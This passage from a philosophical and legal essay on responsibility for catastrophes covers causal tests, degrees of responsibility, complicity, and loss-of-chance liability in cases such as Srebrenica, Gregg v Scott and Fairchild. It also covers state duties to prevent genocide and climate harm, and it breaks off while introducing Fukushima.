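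Halpern would write the mechanism as a set of equations, with a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. His definition then counts David, but not Claire, as a cause. This makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to find out how the poison works. The NESS test has the same limitation after a real disaster. We can use it to decide how to treat several contributors only after engineers or doctors have established what each contribution did.

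The test also does not distinguish contributors who could have acted differently from those who could not. If an earthquake cracked the third factory's tank, its 3 units are as much a cause of the river's death as anyone else's, although the factory's manager could do nothing about them. Braham and van Hees would excuse him, because they hold a person responsible only if that person had an alternative with a higher avoidance potential.

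It would not excuse the managers of the other two factories. They could have kept their own waste out of the river, even if they could do nothing about the total.

### Degrees of responsibility

Even people who accept this view may feel that someone who could have saved the river alone is more responsible than someone who could not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on her alone. If she was not a cause, her degree of responsibility is zero.

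Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won. But if five of the others had voted for the opponent, the score would have been 6–5 and that one voter's choice would have decided the result. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had actually won 6–5, any one of his six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted against him have a degree of 0. In the river example, one factory would have to stop before another could change the outcome, so each has a degree of 1/2.

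These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. The degrees of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, and those of the eleven in the landslide add up to 11/6. A court would have to rescale them before using them to divide the cost of cleaning a river.

Halpern himself calls the definition naive. It doesn't account for the size of a contribution. If one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them, and another controls a single vote, the second voter still gets 1/2 for a victory they both supported. Halpern mentions several possible repairs. One gives weights to the voters. Another sets responsibility at 1/2ᵏ, so that it falls faster as k rises and each voter in the landslide gets only 1/32. A third counts how many of the possible changes would make a person decisive. If one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, three of the eight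 ways the first could change his vote would make the second decisive, so the second gets 3/8. Halpern cites experiments suggesting that people consider both how many changes are needed to make someone decisive and how many ways there are to make them.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility she should expect to have, given what she believes before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks it equally likely that any of them has the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

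Blame can also be judged by beliefs the person did not actually hold. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is zero by his own beliefs, but high by the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern leave it to the courts to decide which beliefs count. Their definition can therefore blame a dam owner who never wondered whether his slope was sound, even though Beckers's definition seemed to excuse him.

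Chockler and Halpern's formula assigns people less responsibility the less they could influence an outcome. But this also means that each member of a large group of wrongdoers may bear little responsibility. If a measure passes by 1,001 votes to 0, each voter's degree of responsibility is only 1/501, and adding more supporters tends to lower it further. Chockler and Halpern do not present this number as a moral verdict. They say their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which seem necessary for judging whether someone acted wrongly.

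### Acts that do harm only together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. On the usual definition of harm, neither of them harmed him, because he would have died from the other's bullet anyway. Parfit accepts this, but he thinks X and Y acted wrongly. An act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

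Parfit then has to explain which acts belong to the set. If X, Y and a passer-by had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but the passer-by has done nothing wrong. So he takes the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. This leaves out the passer-by. It would also leave out Joan, because Washington would have been safe if Elizabeth alone had acted differently. Any two of the three factories make up such a group, so every factory belongs to one.

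Parfit's groups are closely related to Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. The smallest group that includes a given contributor has two members in the river example, six in the 11–0 election and one in the 6–5 election. In each case, the contributor's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of that group.

One could instead give up the usual definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone deciding whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone mistakes one camp for the other and bombs the refugees, who would have died anyway. Most of us would say that it harmed them. Beckers and colleagues propose that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for her than a chosen default. If the default is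 that the refugees live, the bombing harmed them. But people can disagree about the default, as they do when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain.

Parfit's view implies that X and Y together could have saved the victim, not that X alone could have. This is a good answer when the members of a group could realistically have acted together. For example, three factories on one river could have agreed to treat their waste. It is a weaker answer for Charlie and Betty, who did not know about each other, though they attract little sympathy because each was trying to kill the president.

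The hardest case for Parfit is a factory manager who knows that the other two will go on dumping whatever he does. If he closes his plant, his workers will lose their jobs and the river will still die. Parfit does not think we should always join a group effort. In another of his examples, four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person will take your place if you go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Parfit says you should save the ten, since then everyone lives. By similar reasoning, the manager might keep the plant open. Parfit says only that an act *may* be wrong because of the set it belongs to, so a strong enough reason could justify the manager's discharge, though saving a little money on waste treatment would not. Jonathan Glover and Bernard Williams discussed related cases about workers whom others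 would replace.

### Taking part

Christopher Kutz goes further and holds people accountable even if they had almost no effect on the outcome. One of the main examples in his book *Complicity* (2000) is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crewman made an appreciable difference to the firestorm. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, or only for what they could control, hardly any of the crews would be accountable for the destruction of the city. Kutz rejects both conditions and argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally took part in it.

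To take part in this sense, a person must intend to do his share of something that people are doing together. For example, a navigator plots the course as his share of a bombing raid. He may not want the city to burn and may be unable to prevent it, but he is accountable for the harm the raid caused because he intended his work to contribute to it.

This gives different results from the NESS test. A lookout stands outside a bank during a robbery, and nobody comes. It is hard to find a set of events that was sufficient for the robbery only if it included his keeping watch, but he is plainly complicit. The three factories, which may know nothing about each other, are NESS causes of the river's death. But they share no project, so Kutz's main principle does not make any of them accountable for what the others did. Kutz recognises that pollution often works like this and offers a weaker basis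 for accountability in such cases.

Kutz's account is the most exposed to the objection that people cannot be responsible for what they could do nothing about, because it does not require any control over the outcome. It still requires the crewman to have taken part intentionally, so it matters how free he was to refuse, and we might expect less of a conscript facing a court martial than of a volunteer. Kutz also thinks the proper response depends on who is responding. A survivor of the raid may resent the navigator in a way that a fellow airman may not, and neither response has to involve punishment. This makes his conclusion easier to accept, but it leaves open what the navigator owes the survivor.

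The account also depends on how we describe what the group was doing. A fitter maintains the machines at one of the factories, which makes paint and dumps its waste in the river. If the shared project is making paint, he takes part in it, and the death of the river is a side effect. If the project is making paint cheaply by dumping the waste, he seems to take part in the dumping too. His intention may not settle which description is correct, because he may never have thought about the waste.

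## The view that responsibility follows the chance that was lost

Courts often cannot tell whether a precaution would have worked, so they ask whether it probably would have. In English negligence cases, a victim usually recovers her whole loss if her chance of being saved was above 50 per cent, and nothing if it was 50 per cent or less. A hospital that carelessly withholds a treatment will therefore never pay for the result if the treatment had a 45 per cent chance of working, but will always pay in full if the chance was 55 per cent.

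The main alternative is liability for loss of chance, under which a wrongdoer pays in proportion to how much he reduced the chance of a better outcome. For example, a hospital might carelessly leave 100 patients untreated, each of whom loses a leg worth £100,000 in damages.

| | Treatment would have saved 45 legs | Treatment would have saved 55 legs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the carelessness caused | £4.5 million | £5.5 million |
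| Hospital pays under the 50 per cent test | Nothing | £10 million |
| Hospital pays in proportion to the chance | £4.5 million (£45,000 each) | £5.5 million (£55,000 each) |

Under proportional payment, the total is right but every individual award is wrong. In the first column, 45 patients receive less than half of what they lost, and the other 55 receive money for a leg they would have lost anyway. Part of the argument for accepting this is that the 50 per cent test creates poor incentives. Under that test, a hospital that cared only about money would spend nothing on the first treatment and up to £10 million on the second, though the second saves only ten more legs.

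In a 1970s case about a brick worker with dermatitis, the British judge Lord Salmon gave a similar example, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). One employer fails to provide showers and raises his workers' risk of dermatitis from 52 to 90 per cent. He escapes liability, because each worker would probably have fallen ill even with a shower. Another raises the risk from 48 to 60 per cent and is liable. Yet the first employer's carelessness makes 38 in every 100 workers ill, and the second's only 12. Lord Salmon thought such results made no sense. In 2011 Lord Phillips agreed that the test was "inherently capable of producing capricious results" but still regarded it as the law.

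English judges have nevertheless refused to award damages for lost chances in medical cases. In 1987 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the claim of a boy who had injured his hip falling out of a tree. The hospital took five days to diagnose the injury, and there was a 25 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have prevented his disability. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), also decided by the House of Lords, a doctor had wrongly told Mr Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. The nine-month delay cut his prospect of disease-free survival from 42 to 25 per cent, according to e-lawresources' summary of the case. He lost by three votes to two, because even with prompt treatment he would probably not have been cured. Oxford University Press's online guide to the case quotes Lord Nicholls, who dissented, as saying that losing a 45 per cent prospect of recovery was as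 real a loss as losing a 55 per cent one.

### The men in the compound at Srebrenica

Dutch courts have awarded compensation for a much smaller chance. In July 1995 a Dutch battalion of UN peacekeepers, known as Dutchbat, was stationed in Srebrenica, a Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town on 11 July. At least 20,000 refugees fled to Dutchbat's base about five kilometres away, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Mothers of Srebrenica* (2019). Dutchbat let about 5,000 of them inside, including some 350 men and boys. The rest camped outside, in an area the soldiers had marked off with tape.

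On 12 July the Bosnian Serbs sent buses to take the refugees away and pulled men out of the queues. By that evening Dutchbat's commanders knew that these men were in real danger. A lieutenant had reported that their identity papers lay in a heap in the garden of the house where the Serbs were holding the men, and that he "could smell death" inside.

The next day the battalion's deputy commander, Major Franken, had his soldiers list the men in the compound. He faxed the list to authorities in several places and told the Serbs he had done so, hoping this would give the men some protection. The list had 251 names, and about 70 men refused to be on it because they feared it would bring them trouble. Late that afternoon Dutchbat began to send everyone out of the compound. The soldiers did not warn the men or offer them the choice of staying. The men walked out to the buses with their families,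 and the Bosnian Serbs took them away and killed them. In all, they killed about 7,000 men and boys from the enclave in mass executions.

Relatives sued the Dutch state in 2007. The courts held it responsible only for what Dutchbat did after 11 p.m. on 11 July, because the UN had been in control until then. In 2014 a district court in The Hague found the state liable for the deaths of the men from the compound and did not reduce the damages to a percentage.

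Three years later the appeal court estimated the men's chance of survival, as The Hague Court of Appeal's *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017) explains. It considered what would have happened if Dutchbat had told the men about the danger and let them stay in the compound. It assumed that they would have stayed, and that the Serbs would have discovered them before Dutchbat left. The Serbs could then have cut off food and water or taken the men by force. But they had so far left the UN troops in the compound alone, and sparing the peacekeepers seemed to be part of their strategy. The judges put the men's chance of survival at 30 per cent and ordered the state to pay 30 per cent of the relatives' losses.

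The Supreme Court of the Netherlands found this reasoning inadequate. The evidence about Serb strategy was mainly an assumption the Dutch defence minister had voiced on 12 July. The Serbs had left the compound alone when they had no reason to attack it, but that was weak evidence of what they would have done if they had found 350 men hiding there. The court's advocate general, who advises it, had recommended sending the case back to a lower court, but the judges made their own estimate because the case had gone on for so long.

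The judges thought the men's prospects were very bleak. The Serbs had more soldiers and heavier weapons, and in May they had stopped NATO air strikes by taking peacekeepers hostage. But the judges could not rule out that the Serbs would have held back from openly attacking UN troops, or that foreign governments would have put enough pressure on them in time. They called the men's chance small but not negligible, and set it at 10 per cent.

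Each court listed the considerations on both sides and then gave a figure without calculating it. The relatives would have received nothing under the 50 per cent test at either figure.

The men outside the compound had no such chance. Dutchbat had formed a corridor of vehicles and soldiers through which refugees walked to the buses, which made it easier for the Serbs to pick out the men. The appeal court called the soldiers' part in this wrongful but awarded the men's relatives no damages, since the Serbs would have killed the men anyway. The Supreme Court decided that it was not wrongful, because if Dutchbat had stopped helping, the men would have been in just as much danger, and women, children and old people might have been trampled.

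The ruling did not bring the claimants any money. The ten women who sued were not relatives of men from the compound, and Dutch law did not allow the foundation that sued with them to claim damages. Relatives of the 350 could seek compensation under an arrangement that opened in March 2021, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation.

In the hospital example, the 100 patients have separate injuries, so a 45 per cent chance means that treatment would have saved about 45 of them. The men in the Srebrenica compound had a 10 per cent chance, but they would have faced the same standoff together, so probably either most of them would have survived or almost none. The state therefore owes damages equivalent to about 35 deaths, which is almost certainly not the number it could have prevented. Such payments would match the harm done only over many disasters, and few states are responsible for many. This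 weakens the argument from averages for catastrophes generally, but not the argument about incentives, since a government that expects to pay for a tenth of the loss still has some reason to protect a 10 per cent chance of survival.

### Paying for the risk

Sometimes it is clear that somebody's wrongdoing caused a harm, but not whose. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords considered workers who had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers in turn had wrongly exposed them to the dust. The disease might start from one fibre or from many, and nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused it. No employer would have been liable under the but-for test, because each could argue that the others' asbestos might have caused the disease. The judges held that an employer was liable if its wrongful exposure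 had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease. Lord Bingham admitted that this might be unjust to an employer who had done no harm, but he thought it much more unjust to leave the victim without compensation when each employer had failed to protect him from that very disease.

This is a narrow exception. In an earlier case, a premature baby went blind after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen had caused his blindness, and Lord Bingham approved of that decision in *Fairchild*.

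The exception led to proportional payment only briefly. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year and made every such employer liable for the whole loss. The UK Supreme Court applied that rule to Mrs Costello's case in 2011. Asbestos in the general environment gave her a risk of mesothelioma of about 24 in a million, and her employer raised it to about 28 in a million. If the two risks add up, the chance that the employer's asbestos killed her was about 15 per cent, but the employer had to pay in full.

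The Supreme Court of California came closer to proportional liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove it had not made the pills. One company had already done so by showing that it started making DES only after she was born.

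Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority replied that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. This is a good answer if plaintiffs sue most of the industry, but as Richardson pointed out, the few companies within reach of California's courts might have to pay for everyone else. Market-share liability is still easier to defend than the Srebrenica award. If DES caused these injuries, the industry certainly did the harm and the only question is how to divide the damages, whereas Dutchbat's failure to warn the men may have made no difference to anyone.

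In 1962 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin proposed a similar idea for deciding guilt. He developed his theory of risk increase in response to cases like that of the lorry driver who overtook a drunken cyclist too closely. Roxin would compare the risk of death from what the driver did with the risk from careful overtaking. If the driver raised the risk and the cyclist died, the death counts as the driver's doing, even though the cyclist might have died anyway. The driver is not held responsible for the death only if careful overtaking would have been just as dangerous.

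These rules all relax the but-for test, but they put different things in its place:

| Rule | What someone must prove instead | What the wrongdoer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of chance | The wrong removed a real chance of escaping the harm | The same fraction of the loss |
| Increased risk of mesothelioma | The employer wrongly and materially raised the risk of the disease the victim got | The whole loss, since 2006 |
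| Market share | The company sold the same harmful drug, and the companies sued had a substantial share of the market | A share of the loss equal to its market share |
| Roxin's risk increase | The defendant made the death more likely than careful conduct would have | Guilt for the death |

### Whether the numbers mean anything

One objection to paying for lost chances is that judges may be inventing the percentages. In the Srebrenica case, the clearest example, two Dutch courts looked at the same facts and one arrived at three times the other's figure. There were no similar standoffs from which to calculate a rate. In *Gregg* the court had statistics about other patients, but Lord Phillips thought the parties had misused them, and Mr Gregg was still alive nine years after the misdiagnosis. According to the law firm CMS, Lord Phillips preferred a robust test that gave "rough justice" to one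 that courts would sometimes struggle to apply. Baroness Hale feared that paying for lost chances would make personal injury law unpredictable and complex.

Defenders can reply that courts already estimate chances. In 1911 an English court valued a contestant's lost chance of winning a beauty contest, and judges routinely estimate the chance that a broken limb will cause trouble later. The 50 per cent test also requires an estimate, and a small mistake near the threshold is very expensive. If the true chance is 48 per cent and the judge puts it at 52, the wrongdoer pays the whole loss instead of nothing, whereas under a proportional rule he would overpay by 4 per cent of the loss.

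This reply works best for chances near one half. For small chances, errors in the estimate matter much less under the 50 per cent test than under a proportional rule. A judge who cannot choose between 10 and 30 per cent can still be confident that the answer is below 50, but a proportional rule requires the number itself, a probability of necessity that may be very hard to establish. The International Court of Justice avoided numbers when it judged Serbia's failure to prevent the same massacre.

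### Whether a lost chance is a loss

Another objection is that a risk does not harm people unless something happens to them. If extra risk were itself a harm, every worker who breathed asbestos could claim for it, including those who stayed healthy. The majority in *Barker* treated the risk as the damage but allowed claims only from people who had become ill, which is hard to justify if the compensation is for the risk. Baroness Hale disagreed with the majority on this point and held that the damage was the disease.

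In the case of the boy with the injured hip, the House of Lords denied that the hospital had taken any chance from him. His hip was either already beyond saving when he arrived or it was not, and the 25 per cent reflected only the doctors' uncertainty. The Dutch case may be different, because the men's fate would have depended on decisions that Serb commanders and foreign governments had not yet made.

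This also affects how far the view can deal with luck. Suppose an engineer had judged beforehand that each of the two inspectors who went fishing had one chance in five of saving the town below his dam. Then each is responsible for a fifth of the damage to his town. But investigators later find the crack in one dam and the hidden weakness in the other. If we then revise the chances to nearly 100 per cent for the first inspector and zero for the second, the first is responsible for almost all the damage to his town and the second for none, as they would be under van Inwagen's principle.

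The best reply is probably that the harm is the disease or the death, not the loss of a chance the victim owned. On this view, the percentage is a fair way to share the cost of that harm when nobody can find out whether the wrongdoer caused it. This explains why healthy workers cannot claim compensation. But loss of chance then becomes a rule about who pays, and it no longer supports the claim that an inspector is morally responsible for exactly a fifth of a flood.

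### Guilt cannot be divided

A court can order a state to pay 10 per cent of a loss, but it must either convict a soldier of a killing or acquit him. Under Roxin's theory, a court would convict the driver of the whole offence once the prosecution had shown that he raised the risk. His critics say that this denies the driver the benefit of the doubt, because the cyclist might have died anyway. They also say it turns an offence of causing death into one of creating danger, where the death itself is a matter of luck.

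Roxin replied that the prosecution still has to prove the increase in risk, so the driver keeps the benefit of any doubt about that. Traffic rules require drivers to leave a safe distance because nobody can know in advance when it will save a life, and a driver who breaks them should not benefit from the same uncertainty afterwards. This is a good reason to punish dangerous overtaking, but it does not show that the driver killed the cyclist. German courts have generally continued to require proof that careful conduct would have prevented the death. A legislature that wants to punish the risk itself can create an offence of dangerous driving that applies even if nobody dies.

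## The view that breach of a duty to prevent is enough

On the fourth view, a person, company or state with a duty to prevent a harm is responsible for failing to take reasonable measures against it, whether or not the measures would have worked. This view applies the idea behind the offence of dangerous driving to catastrophes.

Lawyers call such a duty an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. A builder who promises to finish a house by June has broken his promise if the house is unfinished in July, however hard he worked. A surgeon promises only to operate with proper care, so whether she keeps her promise depends on how carefully she operates, not on whether the patient survives.

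British employers have had a duty like the surgeon's towards the public since 1974. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the London Science Museum's conviction over poorly maintained cooling towers, which might have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill or that any bacteria had escaped.

### Serbia and the Srebrenica genocide

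The best-known judgment on a state's duty to prevent a catastrophe also concerns Srebrenica. Bosnia sued Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice (2007), the UN's court for disputes between states, decided that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide but that Serbia had neither committed it nor been complicit in it. Serbia would have been complicit only if it had helped the killers while knowing that genocide was under way or about to begin. A state can also breach the duty to prevent by standing by, and the duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

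The judges thought Serbia's leaders must have known of such a risk once the Bosnian Serb army decided to take the enclave. Serbia had close political, military and financial links to that army, and more influence over it than any other state had. On 14 July 1995, three days after the town fell, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to get aid workers and the Red Cross in. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that he had asked Milošević how he could have let the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, kill all those people. According to Clark, Milošević answered, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying it. Serbia claimed it had been powerless but could not show that it had tried anything.

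In paragraph 430 of the judgment, the judges held that Serbia could have breached its duty even if it was right that Mladić would not have listened. A state must "employ all means reasonably available", and it is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures that were within its power and "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide. The judges did not consider whether the measures would have been enough, because this is generally difficult to prove and because several states that each did their duty might together have stopped a genocide that none of them could have stopped alone.

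The argument from combined efforts resembles the case of the three factories on the river. If a state could excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would have failed, a dozen states could stand by and none would be in breach, although together they could have prevented the killing. This is a good reason not to excuse states with little influence, but it fits Serbia less well, since Serbia had more influence than anyone else. A better reason in Serbia's case is that nobody could have known in July 1995 whether pressure on Mladić would work. A duty that applied only when success was certain would rarely require states to act in time.

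Avoidability still plays a small part in deciding whether there was a breach, because a state does not breach its duty by omitting a measure that could not have helped.

Luck plays a part too, because a state breaches this duty only if a genocide actually takes place. If Mladić had changed his mind and let the men go, Serbia would not have been in breach, though it would have been just as passive. Under the 2007 judgment, a negligent state escapes responsibility only if the catastrophe does not happen, whereas under van Inwagen's principle a negligent inspector escapes responsibility for a flood if his visit would not have prevented it.

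### Why Serbia paid nothing

Bosnia also asked for compensation. A state that breaks international law must repair the damage it caused, as far as possible by restoring the situation that would probably have existed without the breach. In paragraph 462 the judges therefore returned to the question they had set aside, whether Serbia would have averted the genocide by doing its duty. They would have ordered Serbia to pay only if they could conclude with a "sufficient degree of certainty" that it would have. They could not, so Bosnia received only a formal declaration that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide.

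There is no contradiction here, although some critics see one. Serbia can have neglected its duty even if Bosnia cannot show that it lost anything as a result.

The outcome does, however, favour states that do nothing. If Serbia had threatened to cut off Mladić's money, whether he hesitated or went ahead anyway would have been some evidence of how he responded to pressure. Because Serbia did nothing, there was no such evidence, and this hurt Bosnia's case. The judges could have required Serbia to prove that its efforts would have failed, but they did not. Nor did they award a fraction of the loss, although the Dutch courts later did so for the men in the compound.

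### A real prospect of a different outcome

The European Court of Human Rights holds a state responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that could have had a "real prospect" of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. This test is easier to meet than the but-for test but seems stricter than the one in paragraph 430. The court has not said how large a chance counts as a real prospect.

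The test comes from *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002). A man in Scotland had abused his partner's children for years, and social workers had failed to monitor the family after a court convicted him of some of the offences. The British government argued that nobody had shown better supervision would have changed anything. The judges replied that the victims did not have to pass a but-for test.

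The Strasbourg court used the same reasoning in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), where the authorities had repeatedly dropped cases against a violent husband before he shot his mother-in-law dead. It did so again in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), where the state had no effective way of protecting pupils in church-run primary schools from sexual abuse. Each applicant received €30,000 in damages, so the Strasbourg test can lead to payment where the International Court of Justice's approach would not.

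In all three cases the state could plausibly have protected the victims by itself, unlike in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). There, an association of older Swiss women, who are at particular risk in heatwaves, complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. Switzerland emits roughly a thousandth of the world's greenhouse gases, so even a perfect Swiss policy would make almost no difference to Swiss summers, which lawyers call the "drop in the ocean" argument.

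The judges rejected it. In their view, each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot escape it by pointing to what other states do. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life and the right of access to a court, as Reich explains in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*. Switzerland had set no national limit on its total emissions and had missed its earlier targets. Two climate scientists in Zurich, Sonia Seneviratne and Andreas Fischlin, had told the European Court of Human Rights that science alone could not determine a country's exact fair share. But they thought that by every criterion Switzerland should do more than the average country, and that it was lagging behind comparable countries.

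The real-prospect test does not clearly lead to this result. If the outcome is a heatwave in Zurich, Swiss emissions cuts had no real prospect of preventing it and could have made it milder only by an amount too small to notice. If we count the measures of all states together, the prospect is real, but we are no longer testing what Switzerland could have done. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, calls the judgment's reasoning on causation confusing and the judges' application of the test unclear. The argument from combined efforts in *Bosnia v. Serbia* would have supported the result more directly.

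### Due diligence and the climate

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on states' duties to protect the climate, without ruling on any particular state. The judges adopted the standard from *Bosnia v. Serbia*. A state is responsible if it fails to take the measures within its power to prevent significant harm to the climate, but not merely because such harm occurs.

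They added that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". This seems to go further than the 2007 judgment, which held that a state could not breach its duty to prevent genocide unless a genocide occurred. The two decisions can differ because the judges said in 2007 that they were not laying down a rule for every duty to prevent.

Both decisions require due diligence, which is the care that one can reasonably expect of a particular state in its circumstances.

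| | Preventing genocide (2007) | Protecting the climate (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The state must act once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk | It must also look for scientific evidence, and must not wait for certainty |
| Power | More is due from a state that is close to the killers or has strong links with them | More is due from a state with more money, technology and administrative capacity |
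| Law | The state may act only within international law | It must take account of current international rules and standards |
| Other states | It must act even if its own efforts would not be enough | It must also try in good faith to co-operate with them |

Under the climate opinion, the standard is stricter when the harm is more likely or more serious, and for richer countries. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be in breach. Other states must pass and enforce laws that limit emissions, including those of private companies. They must also assess the effects of large projects in advance, and sometimes warn and consult their neighbours. If a government lets an oil company emit without limit, the government is responsible for its own failure to regulate, whether or not the company's emissions count as an act of the state.

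Making the duty depend on a state's capacity and influence partly brings back the question of whether its efforts would have succeeded, which the judges had called irrelevant. A state with strong links to the killers has to do more mainly because its efforts are more likely to help prevent the killing. But judges assess that likelihood from what the state could have known at the time, so they don't have to establish what would have happened. This is fairer than judging by the result and much easier to apply.

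It can still be hard to say how much effort is enough. According to Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, the judges in 2007 avoided spelling out what the duty requires by holding states responsible only for manifest breaches. Serbia was an easy case because it did nothing. The judgment offers little guidance about a state that makes a small effort, such as sending a letter and making two telephone calls.

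For compensation, the judges in 2025 still required a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the damage. Some governments had argued that nobody could ever prove such a link for climate change, and others that courts should presume it. The judges rejected both positions and divided the question into two steps. A claimant must first show that the event or trend that did the damage can be attributed to climate change, which is often a scientific question, and then show how far a particular state is to blame for the damage. Foster (2025) sees this as a possible way to establish causation.

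That pathway may be more promising for climate change than for genocide. A state that emits too much adds slightly to the warming whatever other states do, and scientists can estimate how much each state has emitted. A court could in principle make that state pay for a share of the damage. Pressure from Serbia, by contrast, might have saved thousands of people or nobody. The judges also noted that a court may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum when the exact extent of the damage is uncertain. This would not have helped Bosnia, which could not prove that Serbia's inaction had caused any of the deaths.

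### Responsible for the massacre, or for not trying

The judges held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent a genocide because it had made no attempt to do so. They left open whether an attempt would have saved anyone, and warned that their finding did not imply that Serbia could have prevented the genocide.

Understood in this way, the fourth view is compatible with van Inwagen's principle. Serbia could have avoided doing nothing, so it can be responsible for doing nothing. Under the principle, Serbia is responsible for the massacre itself only if it could have prevented it, and the judges required something very similar before they would order compensation. Supporters of the fourth view can accept all this and need only add that responsibility for outcomes is not the only kind that matters.

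Many survivors will find this too little. When they call Serbia responsible, they mean responsible for the deaths, not for a lack of effort. A supporter of this view can reply that a failure is worse when more is at stake, so ignoring a serious risk of genocide is a grave wrong even if acting would have changed nothing. That seems right about blame, but it doesn't make Serbia partly responsible for the deaths.

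The duty also binds every state with the power to restrain a genocide "in any degree", so many governments may have neglected it in July 1995. Serbia's neglect was worse because it had more influence, but a finding that dozens of states did too little would not establish which of them could have stopped the killing.

### Whether a finding without payment deters anyone

A declaration does little harm to the government found in breach. Bosnia obtained its declaration more than eleven years after the massacre, and the judges refused its request for guarantees that Serbia would not repeat the wrong. A government deciding whether to quarrel with an ally over a coming atrocity knows that the quarrel will harm its interests, while doing nothing may lead only to a critical judgment many years later. It might avoid even that by sending a few protests for the record, since only a manifest failure breaches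 the duty.

Such findings can still embarrass governments and help their critics, but the effect is hard to measure. In the same 2007 judgment, the judges found that Serbia was breaking its duty to help the war crimes tribunal in The Hague by not doing what it could to find and arrest Mladić. Serbia arrested him in 2011, but by then the European Union had made his arrest a condition of Serbia's progress towards membership, which probably mattered more.

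A finding of breach is more useful while there is still harm to prevent. Under the 2025 opinion, a state in breach of its climate duties must stop the breach and go on performing those duties, even if nobody has proved any damage. Strasbourg judgments are also followed up by the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives that supervises what the losing state does, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded to that judgment by declaring that Switzerland was already doing enough. The committee has since examined the government's account of its measures, which campaigners dispute, but it has little power beyond making repeated requests.

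Health and safety law takes a simpler approach and fines employers for exposing people to a risk, even if no one is harmed. An employer who expects a fine has a reason to clean the cooling towers before anyone falls ill. Neither the International Court of Justice nor the Strasbourg court can fine a state in this way.

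## Which alternative counts, and whose knowledge

Unless the law punishes the risk itself, anyone who blames an agent for a catastrophe has to say what the agent should have done instead, and there are usually several options. In the lawsuits over the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japanese judges considered the same tsunami, power station and warnings. They disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented the accident, largely because they had different preventive measures in mind.

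### The warnings and the wave

Fukushima Daiichi is on Japan's Pacific coast and belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company, or TEPCO. The buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. If grid power failed, cooling the reactors depended on emergency generators and switchboards, which were on the ground floor or in the basement.

In July 2002 a government earthquake committee published a long-term assessment of the ocean trench off that coast. An earthquake in the northern part of the trench had caused a large tsunami in 1896. The committee thought a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. It estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that one would happen somewhere along the trench within 30 years, with a tsunami magnitude (a measure of an earthquake's size based on the waves it causes) of about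 8.2.

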